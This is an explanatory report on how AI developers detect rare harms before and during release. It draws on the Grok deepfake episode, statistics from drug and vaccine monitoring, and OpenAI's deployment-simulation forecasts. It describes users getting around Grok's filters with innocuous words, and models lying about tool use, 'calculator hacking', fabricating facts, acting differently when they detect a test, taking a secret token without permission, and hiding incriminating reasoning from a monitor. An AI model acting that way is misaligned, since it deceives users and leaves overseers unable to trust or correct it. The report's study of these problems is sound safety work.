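| January 8 | xAI blocks @Grok from answering prompts for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people, and limits its image generation to paying X subscribers |
| January 14 | xAI extends the block to the private version of Grok inside X and to the separate Grok app and website |
| By March 19 | xAI limits the Imagine image tool in the app and on the website to paying subscribers |

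The January entries are based on what the companies told the Commissioner, and they look rather generous. Conger and colleagues reported on January 22 that people could still make sexual content privately in the app and on the website. X said in a January 14 statement, quoted by DW, that it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

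The first technical restriction came 11 days after the companies knew of the abuse, and the second came after 17. The Center's count begins on December 29, one day after the companies knew, so all of its estimated 3 million sexualised images were made during this delay. Very few cases were needed to recognise the hazard, and nearly all the harm came afterwards, while image editing was open to everyone on X. Even with the same delay, opening it to only 1% of users would have reduced the total to something like 30,000 images, if use had scaled in proportion.

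xAI had already had a warning from earlier use. Its privacy assessment rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk, given the existing safeguards. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that xAI had not considered what would happen if a large number of users tried to generate them. xAI misjudged how many people might exploit the fault as much as it misjudged the model. A fault that causes occasional trouble with a few users can cause far more when many people learn of it on the same day.

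The restrictions reduced the abuse but did not end it. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53% of images from around the turn of the year. By January 13 and 14 the nonprofit's figure was close to 10%, according to the Commissioner. In March X told the Commissioner that "unwanted sexual content violations" had fallen by about half, but did not give the baseline. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, examined 50,041 public conversations from February 19 to March 27 in which Grok had made an image. In about 3% of them, a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and received one. These cases appeared throughout the period, and 170 repeat requesters, about a fifth of the users involved, accounted for more than half of them.

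These patches were hard to get right because users kept getting around them with innocent-sounding words such as "paint" and "floss", or through a series of small edits. Turning off the image tool would have been simple. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada recommended doing so until the companies could show that their safeguards worked, but the companies replied that this wasn't warranted. Because the companies controlled all the software, much of the remaining lag was their choice.

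Removing the images was also slow. On January 15, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, and some images from deleted posts could still be opened at their direct web addresses. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that Wired had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website.

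### The slow spread of AI into consequential work

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the idea that AI arrives overnight. They define adoption as use, and argue that a product available to everyone tomorrow may still take decades to change how people work. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, though it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. They also looked at about 50 kinds of software used to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Organisations hold back where errors could have serious consequences, regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration slow them further, and much of the knowledge a new system would need is not written down. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electric motors,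 because they first had to rearrange the whole building.

The survey figures are now more than two years old, but researchers still make the argument. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace more than progress in AI itself. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, made an exception for some future discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects a revolution that could take a century, but in September he called AI "still a rounding error in everyday life" (*When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, 2026).

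They are probably right about new uses of AI. Whether that makes overnight releases safe depends on whether one measures availability, light use or reliance. Availability means people can use a model if they like. Light use means asking it things when the answer matters little. Reliance means acting on its output without checking, or building a job or a business process around it. An overnight release changes availability at once, and it changes light use just as fast when the model is built into an app that people already open every day, but reliance takes much longer to build.

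Slow growth in reliance limits harm, though less than it may seem, because light users are so numerous. Suppose a billion light users each face a 1 in 10 million risk of harm each day, and 10 million people who rely on the model each face a risk 100 times as high. Each group would then suffer about 100 cases a day.

The larger problem is that a company can replace the model inside a product people already rely on. A firm may spend three years learning to trust an AI help desk, testing it on easy questions before giving it difficult ones. When the supplier brings out a new model, the help desk can switch in an afternoon, and the firm then trusts the new model as much as the old one without having tested it. It is as if a carmaker could change the brakes on every car already on the road. The slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe protects people when an organisation first adopts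 AI, but much less when the supplier replaces the model for the fourth or fifth time.

How much protection an overnight release loses depends on the customer. A careful firm can keep a fixed version in its product and test the next one before switching, and a regulator can require this by treating a new model as a new product. Their point about regulation is therefore strongest in hospitals and other places where somebody has to approve the change. It is much weaker for a small company whose software always calls the latest model, and for free ChatGPT users, who get whichever model OpenAI serves.

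Slow adoption also doesn't protect people who never adopted the product. Women could appear in Grok's pictures without having an xAI account or trusting its model with any task. Before Grok, anyone who wanted to make and spread such a picture had to find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the image in private and then post it somewhere else. Fontana and colleagues point out that on X, a single public reply replaced all these steps.

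Grok also shows how quickly heavy use can follow availability. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the two differ, since image editing had been available through @Grok for about eight months without anything on this scale. But then the number of images rose fourteenfold from one nine-day period to the next. X's users already had the tool, while a car buyer who sees a craze on television still has to find the money and wait for delivery.

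In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge one accident that slow adoption wouldn't contain. If a single AI agent controlled almost every consumer device, its misbehaviour could destroy data on a catastrophic scale. They regard such concentration of power as a bigger problem than the accident and want policies that favour decentralisation.

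## How many users it takes to detect a rare harm

The earlier examples assumed that people would recognise a fault after 20 cases. The real number depends on how often the same harm happens without the product and how many of the cases people connect to the product. Half a dozen cases can be enough for a distinctive harm, but it can take more than a thousand for a medical emergency that might have happened anyway. Even a stage with 10 million users may then be too small to reveal the fault.

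### When a stage passes without a case

Suppose a company gives a new model to n users, and the model harms each of them with probability p during the stage, independently of the others. One user escapes harm with probability 1 − p, so all of them escape with probability

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

The approximation is good when p is small. The probability of seeing no cases falls to 5% when np is about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. So if the true rate were above 3/n, a stage with n users would have no cases less than one time in 20. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If no cases appear among n users, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n.

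*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or even no complications in their keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death could still have a death rate of 3%.

The table applies the rule to three cohort sizes, where a cohort is the group of users exposed at a given stage. The last column assumes the company then releases the model to a billion people for the same length of time.

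| Users in the cohort, none harmed | Highest rate still possible | People harmed among a billion at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 300 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may well be zero. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators use the rule to decide how common to call a side effect that appeared only after a drug went on sale, which can make the side effect look more common than it is.

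The rule also assumes that the company would hear about every case. If it hears about only 1% of them, a cohort of 10 million gives it as much information as a fully observed cohort of 100,000, and the limit in the last column rises from 300 people to 30,000.

### When the harm also happens without the product

Most serious harms have other causes too. Among 10 million people, some will have a heart attack or take the wrong dose of a medicine in any given week, and many of them will have used a chatbot beforehand. A company therefore has to check whether there are more cases than usual.

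Let B be the number of cases expected without any fault. Even if nothing is wrong, the count varies from one period to the next, typically by about √B when cases occur independently. (With 100 expected, counts between 90 and 110 are ordinary.) If the company raises an alarm when the count passes B + 1.645√B, chance alone will trigger it about 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of catching a real fault, the average count with the fault has to lie another 0.842√B above that line. The excess therefore has to be at least

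(1.645 + 0.842) × √B ≈ 2.5√B

The expected background grows in proportion to time, but its random variation grows only with the square root of time, so a steady excess eventually stands out. With b background cases and x extra cases a week, the excess after w weeks is xw and has to reach 2.5√(bw). Solving for w gives

w = 6.25 × b / x²

Suppose 10 million people use a new model. Each week, 30 of them would have a certain kind of emergency anyway, and the model causes 10 more. If the company learns of every case, it needs 6.25 × 30 / 100 = 1.875 weeks to detect the harm, and the model harms about 19 people in that time.

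Now suppose that people report only 1% of the emergencies as linked to the chatbot, whether or not the chatbot caused them. The company sees, on average, 0.3 background cases and 0.1 extra cases a week. Detection then takes about 188 weeks, or more than three and a half years, and the model harms 1,875 people in that time.

| People using the model | Share of cases linked | Time to detect | Harmed by then |
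|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100% | about 2 weeks | 19 |
| 10 million | 1% | about 188 weeks | 1,875 |
| 1 billion | 1% | about 2 weeks | 1,875 |
| 1 billion | 100% | about 3 hours | 19 |

Releasing the model to a billion people cuts the time to detection back to two weeks, but the model then harms 1,000 people a week instead of 10, so about 1,875 people are harmed before detection either way. In general, this total is 6.25 × (b/x) divided by the share of cases linked, so it doesn't depend on the number of users. As in the 20-case example, a smaller release reduces harm mainly during the correction lag.

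(These waits are slightly too short, because the extra cases vary randomly as well. Allowing for that adds about a tenth. The formula is also rough when the counts are very small.)

No company will hold a model at 10 million users for 188 weeks. If it waits two weeks, it can expect to have heard of 0.2 extra cases, and it will probably conclude that the model is safe and release it to everybody. Better reporting would help much more than any realistic extension of the stage. If people linked 10% of the cases to the model instead of 1%, detection would take 19 weeks, during which 188 people would be harmed. Drug safety reviewers allow for missing reports by repeating their calculations with the number of cases multiplied by up to 10, according to *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*. This makes them less likely to dismiss a real problem, but it doesn't help when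 there are no reports.

### A harm that stands out

The background rate matters much less if the harm looks unusual. In spring 2021, European regulators received 222 reports of clots in the veins of the brain or abdomen among 34 million people who had received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, or 6.5 per million. That rate might have been within the normal range, but the patients also had low counts of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after COVID-19 Vaccination* recounts that this combination was unusual enough for several countries to suspend the vaccine.

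American doctors recognised the same combination after very few cases. US agencies authorised the Janssen vaccine on February 27, 2021, and recommended a pause on April 13, after six reports among about 6.8 million doses. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) describes the review that followed. By April 21 there were 15 confirmed cases, and three of the patients had died. A count of all blood clots would probably have missed the problem at that stage.

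Some faults in AI products stand out in this way. People could see that Grok's public replies contained sexualised pictures without needing a baseline. But if a chatbot's advice leads someone to take too much of a medicine, the overdose looks like any other to the hospital.

### How many miles a driverless car needs

The same calculations show why test drives alone can't prove that driverless cars are safe. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock started from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

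That assumes perfect performance. Showing that the cars are really better takes far longer:

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate to within 20%, if it equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
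| A rate 20% lower than human drivers' (80% power) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row uses the same values, 1.645 and 0.842, as the detection rule above. For deaths, that test would take the fleet of 100 cars about 500 years. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, the required distance would rise to 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would also need simulations and other methods, that some uncertainty would remain at launch, and that regulators should plan to revise their rules as evidence came in.

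Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven about as many miles as the smallest figure given for deaths. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports the company's estimate that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have been. At the 2013 rate, human driving would have led to about three deaths over that distance, too few for a useful comparison.

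Crashes of all kinds are common enough to compare much sooner. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) described an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Over that distance, Waymo would have had about 64 crashes and human drivers about 203. By the rule above, a difference of 36 would have been enough, and the actual difference was 139. This is good evidence about crashes in the places where Waymo drives, but weaker evidence about deaths, since fatal crashes may have different causes from minor ones.

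In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, a reliability researcher objected to part of Kalra and Paddock's reasoning. Their calculation assumes that people know nothing about the car except its mileage. Developers of driverless cars always take many other precautions, so it is more useful to ask how much safe driving adds to the confidence people already had. The researcher's group has also worked on how to carry that confidence over when the car or its use changes. Even so, the researcher thinks strong claims of safety remain hard to prove. The point about changes matters for AI models too, because a company that replaces its model every two months can't simply add up the safe use of all the old ones.

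Chatbots accumulate use much faster than cars accumulate miles. A new model with a billion weekly users passes 275 million user-weeks in two days. But a chatbot company's logs end with the conversation, so they don't record any harm that follows, whereas a serious car crash leaves a wreck and usually a police report.

### Checking the counts every week

The 5% chance of a false alarm applies only if a company looks at its data once. In practice it would look every week or every day, and each additional look raises the overall chance of a false alarm.

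Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. If a trial compares two equally good treatments and researchers test the accumulating results at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% with five looks, 19% with 10, 25% with 20 and 37% with 100. Researchers who never stop looking are certain to get one eventually. In 33 of the 40 cancer trials Pocock surveyed, researchers analysed the results while the trial was running, and most had no rule for when to stop.

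Pocock proposed fixing the number of looks at the data beforehand and requiring stronger evidence at each one. To keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, each test must use a significance level of about 1.6% with five looks, or about 1% with 10. In one lymphoma trial with five looks, 53% of patients responded to one drug combination and 34% to the other. The difference would have been significant at the 5% level in a single test, but it didn't meet the stricter standard, and Pocock judged the result interesting but inconclusive.

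Stricter tests take longer. In the example with 10 million users and every case linked, lowering the alarm level from 5% to 1% raises the multiplier from 2.5 to about 3.2 and the wait from two weeks to three. Watching for many harms increases the need for strict tests, because each added test is another chance of a false alarm. A company that tests for 20 unrelated harms, once each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

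Vaccine monitors have the most experience detecting rare harms. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health insurers that also provide care, connects patients' vaccination records to their later diagnoses. It covered over nine million people when *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) described its methods. Since 2005, the Datalink has checked new vaccines in near real time, often weekly.

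The project's researchers began with a test from factory quality control that, as data arrive, compares the hypothesis of no added risk with that of an added risk of a size chosen in advance. The result depended too heavily on the size chosen. If a vaccine raises a risk by 20%, a test for a 20% increase will tend to find a problem, but a test for a doubling will tend to find none, because a 20% increase is closer to no increase than to a doubling.

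Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician on the project, solved this by letting the data determine the size of the added risk. His method is called the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. In its simplest form, if c cases have occurred by a given week and μ were expected, the test calculates

c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

whenever c is larger than μ, and zero otherwise. This is the logarithm of how many times more probable the count is under the best-fitting rate than under the normal one. With 40 cases where 30 were expected, it comes to 1.5. After a second week like that (80 cases against 60) it is 3.0, and it keeps growing if the excess is real. If the excess was luck, it tends to shrink back.

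Before monitoring starts, the researchers set one threshold for the whole period, high enough that the results have only a 5% probability of ever crossing it by chance. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains that the threshold depends on how many times they plan to check the data and how much data they expect at each check. They can also divide the 5% among the checks in proportion to the data that have arrived, as *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* describes. Software companies can use similar tests when deciding how fast to widen a rollout.

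The Datalink found that toddlers given a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox had about twice as many seizures as those who got the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection. Individual reports could hardly have shown this, because seizures with fever are common at that age. The official advice changed after the finding. When a few recipients of a new meningitis vaccine developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, the Datalink showed no increase in the disease among vaccinated people, and vaccination continued.

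A statistical comparison can still mislead if harms were recorded differently in the baseline period. In an early trial of the system, a newer whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause more seizures than the one it replaced, although earlier studies had shown the opposite. The insurers had probably become better at recording seizures over the years, which made the newer vaccine look worse. A chatbot company could make the same mistake if it introduced a "report a problem" button in the same week as a new model.

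Records also arrive late. In *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, a review by Pfizer researchers, Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025) noted that some Datalink studies wait 12 weeks for the data to be nearly complete. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Luna for free users after about nine weeks, so a monitor with that delay would have started analysing the model after it had been replaced. Late corrections to old records are also a problem because, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out, most sequential tests assume that data used in earlier looks don't change.

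### Where the arithmetic breaks down

All these formulas assume that users are interchangeable and that their risks are steady and independent, but early users often differ from later ones. Gandhi and colleagues note that the first people to get a vaccine tend to be at higher risk of illness, which can cause false alarms. In the first months of the shingles vaccine Shingrix, monitoring showed a fivefold risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, but the increase didn't stay that large. With AI models, the error could easily be a missed harm instead. People who pay for a chatbot probably include fewer children than those on the free plan, so finding few problems among subscribers in the first stage is weak evidence that the model is safe for children.

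A rare harm is hardest to detect when it falls on a small group. For the Janssen vaccine, MacNeil and colleagues reported 7.0 clotting cases per million doses in women aged 18 to 49, but 0.9 per million in women aged 50 and over. If a million older women had received the vaccine first, the chance of seeing no cases would have been e^(−0.9), or about 41%, compared with about 0.1% among a million younger women.

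Even a representative cohort may contain few of the people at risk. If one person in 10,000 has a condition that makes a chatbot's advice dangerous, a cohort of 10 million includes 1,000 of them. Even if none of them comes to harm, the risk for each person with the condition could still be as high as 1 in 333, by the rule of three. An excess of harm is much easier to see if the company looks at this group separately, but it has to know which group to look at, and testing more groups produces more false alarms.

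Misuse doesn't have a steady rate either. Someone who finds a way around a model's safeguards during a small release has a reason to keep it secret until the model reaches everyone, since using the workaround early might get it fixed. Others don't try until they see someone else succeed. For instance, the first eight months of Grok's image editing were a poor guide to how people misused it later.

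Some failures affect many users at once. For example, a malicious instruction planted on a popular website could mislead every AI agent that reads the page that day. For failures like this, two weeks of use by ten million people counts as a single two-week trial. If such events happen once a year on average, there is a 96% chance that two weeks will pass without one, however many people use the model. To show with 95% confidence that they happen less than once a year on average, the company would need three years without any.

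Even one catastrophe is too many. Suppose people wanted the chance of one during a model's time in service to be below 1 in 1,000. By the rule of three, showing this from experience alone would take about 3,000 such periods without a catastrophe. At nine weeks each, that is more than 500 years, and the calculation assumes that every model is as safe as the last.

Evidence for harms this rare or this serious has to come from something other than counting victims. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may give only safe answers in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They estimate how likely each test question is to produce a dangerous answer, and use the highest of these probabilities to forecast what will happen with up to 1,000 times as many questions. A company can do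 this before release, and it can also rerun past conversations using the new model to see where its answers go wrong.

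## Estimating failure rates from past conversations before release

A company with a billion weekly users has an enormous supply of past conversations. By running them through an unreleased model, it can see how the model answers ordinary requests while nobody is exposed to it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this and compare its forecasts with what happened after release. The method, called Deployment Simulation, has six steps:

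1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details. Cut each one off after a message from the user, which discards the old model's reply and everything after it.
2. Let the unreleased model answer that message.
3. Search the answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list and freeze the graders. (A grader is an AI model with written instructions for deciding whether an answer shows a certain behaviour.)
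5. Count the flagged answers. If a grader flags 20 in 100,000, the forecast for that behaviour is 20 per 100,000.
6. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation. If the user had already exchanged ten messages with the old model, the new model receives all ten and replies to the user's next message.

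### How good the forecasts were

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4 they forecast the rates of 20 behaviours. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as help with violence, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

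They compared these forecasts with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's older "Challenging Prompts" tests, which consist of real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. These tests cover only nine of the behaviours. The other used the previous model's rate for each behaviour as the forecast.

The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

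| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across the releases was off by a factor of 1.5.

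The simulation did best at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Among harmful-content categories whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, while the older tests did so in 7. Three of the older tests' six misses were for extremism, where they had found no unsafe answers from either model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation's lead shrinks to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10. A company also can't know beforehand which rates will change a lot. Over all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the older tests 16 times.

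The simulation was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. It came closer in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was slightly worse. The score for each category was

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate and the graders flagged K of N real replies. A lower score is better, since it means the observed count was less surprising under the forecast. This formula gives common behaviours most of the weight. The forecast for fabricated facts, 2.5 times too low, cost the simulation more than the one for calculator hacking, which was 21 times too low. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have come out ahead. It also did better where rates changed at least 1.5-fold, coming closer in 8 of 11 categories, against 3 of 9 where they changed less.

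The researchers registered two sets of GPT-5.4 forecasts, only the first before the model came out. They registered that set on March 6, 2026, then made the simulation more realistic and registered the second on April 20, the day before they looked at the results. The March set was not significantly better than either simpler method. The April set at first appeared to clearly beat the older tests (p = 0.006), but the researchers then found a mistake that had understated those tests' performance. Correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047, and Williams and colleagues say that this result shouldn't count as confirmation.

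### Calculator hacking

OpenAI calls it "calculator hacking" when a model does arithmetic with its web browser tool and presents this as a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers later simulated that release and found that their automated search would have caught the behaviour before any user encountered it. This is the method's only demonstrated discovery. It was made in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common.

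The same behaviour then produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations again. The mix of requests was now correct, so any remaining gap had to come from differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how tools responded. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Engineers can probably fix much of this, but until they do, a low forecast gives little reassurance about behaviour that involves tools.

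Tools are hard to simulate because the researchers can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, where it might cause the damage they are trying to predict. OpenAI therefore has another AI model generate the tools' responses. To test how realistic these are, a third model compares a real and a simulated record of the same coding task and picks the one it thinks is real. At first it mistook the simulated record for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator aids such as the original record and a copy of the code, this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

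### Use in later releases

OpenAI has made the method part of its releases, though it hasn't always been able to check the forecasts. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, called the pipeline "still experimental". By July, the company had changed the pipeline so much that it could no longer fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with real use, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

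For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise about 40% from GPT-5.5, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad responses on mental health would fall about 40%. OpenAI judged that these differences didn't materially change the overall risk. With the test it used, one in ten unchanged categories would appear statistically significant by chance, and OpenAI didn't correct for testing several categories. The forecasts covered only Sol, while free users got the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna the following month.

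One reason to use real conversations is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of examples in each group of conventional tests.

That advantage looks weaker for a newer model doing office work. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a simulation of 54,218 of the company's own coding tasks. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from a mix of models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as taking a secret access token without permission, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Excluding tasks where either model showed awareness of being tested made little difference to the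 gap.

The flags depend on a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so some of the drop in flags could reflect less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour. In *GPT-5.6*, a response to the earlier system card, the blogger thezvi had raised a similar worry. He welcomed measuring behaviour on ordinary traffic, but thought that relying on incriminating reasoning would eventually produce models that hide it.

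### A version outsiders can run

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users agreed to have their conversations published in return for free use of ChatGPT. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five newer OpenAI models answer messages from about 100,000 of these conversations.

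WildChat worked surprisingly well for its age. For the three models that Williams and colleagues compared, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, versus 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a behaviour 64% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. WildChat conversations elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although they were at least a year older than the model.

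The forecasts were much worse for behaviours related to tools and long tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Outsiders also cannot see the models' private reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviours only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies. Their ranking almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, for the 11 models that appeared in both. Ordinary chats may contain some evidence about serious misconduct, or both rankings may mostly reflect everyday faults such as made-up facts. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know which explanation is right.

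### Behaviours too rare for the sample

Williams and colleagues also searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They estimated that the lowest rate they could reliably detect was about 0.003%, or one in 35,000. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten such behaviours, the chance that at least one would appear fewer than ten times would be at most 5%. This assumes the search catches every behaviour that appears ten times or more. By the rule of three, a behaviour as rare as about one in 233,000 would probably appear at least once, but one odd answer is easy to overlook.

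The simulations before release used smaller samples, and OpenAI doesn't expect them to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If a billion people sent one message each, a behaviour at that rate would still produce 5,000 bad replies.

Jones and colleagues get further by extracting more information from each question. A model gives a probability to every word it might write next. Multiplying these along a chosen dangerous sentence gives the probability p that the model would write it, even if it would take a hundred million attempts to see it happen. The researchers found that the riskiest question in a larger set tends to have a predictably higher p. For n questions, roughly,

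−log₁₀ p = c × n^(−d)

They estimate c and d from the ten riskiest questions in the test. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a p of 1 in 100 million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a p of 1 in 10,000. Then −log₁₀ p has halved from 8 to 4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase, it reaches 2 at 10,000 questions and 1 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 questions would then get the dangerous answer one time in ten, even though the original test would almost certainly have produced no dangerous answers.

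The researchers tried this on Anthropic models with machine-written requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. That is imprecise, but it may be enough to show whether a failure is likely to appear. Over a wider range of test sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests' scores.

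Nobody has tested extrapolating by another factor of about 11,000, from 90,000 questions to a billion. Jones and colleagues also drew the test questions and the later ones from the same source, but real attackers change their questions when the first ones fail.

Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could include a larger share of risky conversations than real traffic does, then correct for the difference. If one kind of conversation makes up 1% of real traffic and half the sample, each of its failures would count as one fiftieth of a failure. This would reveal rare failures with fewer conversations, provided the company already knows which kinds are risky.

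### Missing requests and missing consequences

How often a failure occurs depends on what people ask and how the model answers. If a share s of messages are of a certain kind, and the model answers a fraction q of them badly, the overall rate is the sum of s × q over all kinds. Deployment Simulation measures q for the new model but takes s from the old model's users.

Suppose one in 100,000 past messages asks for something harmful, and the new model complies half the time. The forecast failure rate is 0.5 per 100,000 messages. If the new model is good at this task and requests become 100 times as common, the real rate is 50 per 100,000. With Grok's image editing, replaying earlier requests could have shown that the model would comply, but not how many people would soon make such requests.

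The OpenAI study left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not allowed the company to use their data to improve its models. People may well choose temporary chats for the subjects they most want to keep private.

The graders also assess only what the model writes, not what happens to the person who reads it, so a simulation can't measure h, the chance of harm to each user per day. Two wrong answers can get the same label even if only one reader acts on the advice, and a harmful answer that looks reasonable may get no label.

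The user never responds to a simulated reply, whereas a real conversation can go on for weeks, with each answer influencing the next question. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI simulated several exchanges instead of one and found no meaningful improvement in its estimates. But a simulated user can't show what real users will do with a new ability. The first evidence of that has to come from people who have the new model, often the company's own staff.

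## Releasing to a small share of users first

A staged rollout collects evidence from people who have the new version while most users still have the old one. Software companies have released ordinary apps this way for years and have worked out how to choose the early users, how fast to add more and when to stop. The method catches faults that do immediate, obvious damage very well, but it can fail completely when the company measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025.

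### How a staged rollout works

The company picks a small share of users at random, perhaps 1%, and gives them the new version. The others keep the old one and serve as a comparison group. The choice is random because volunteers and paying customers differ from other users in ways that could affect the results. Comparing the groups over the same days also avoids the problem vaccine monitors had with old records. If a news story sends a million worried people to a chatbot, both groups will include them in similar proportions.

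Before starting, the company decides what to measure, such as crashes, complaints, flagged answers or how often people come back. It also decides how bad a result would make it stop. If the new version does worse than that, the company switches those users back to the old one. Otherwise it increases the share, perhaps to 5%, then 20%, then 50%.

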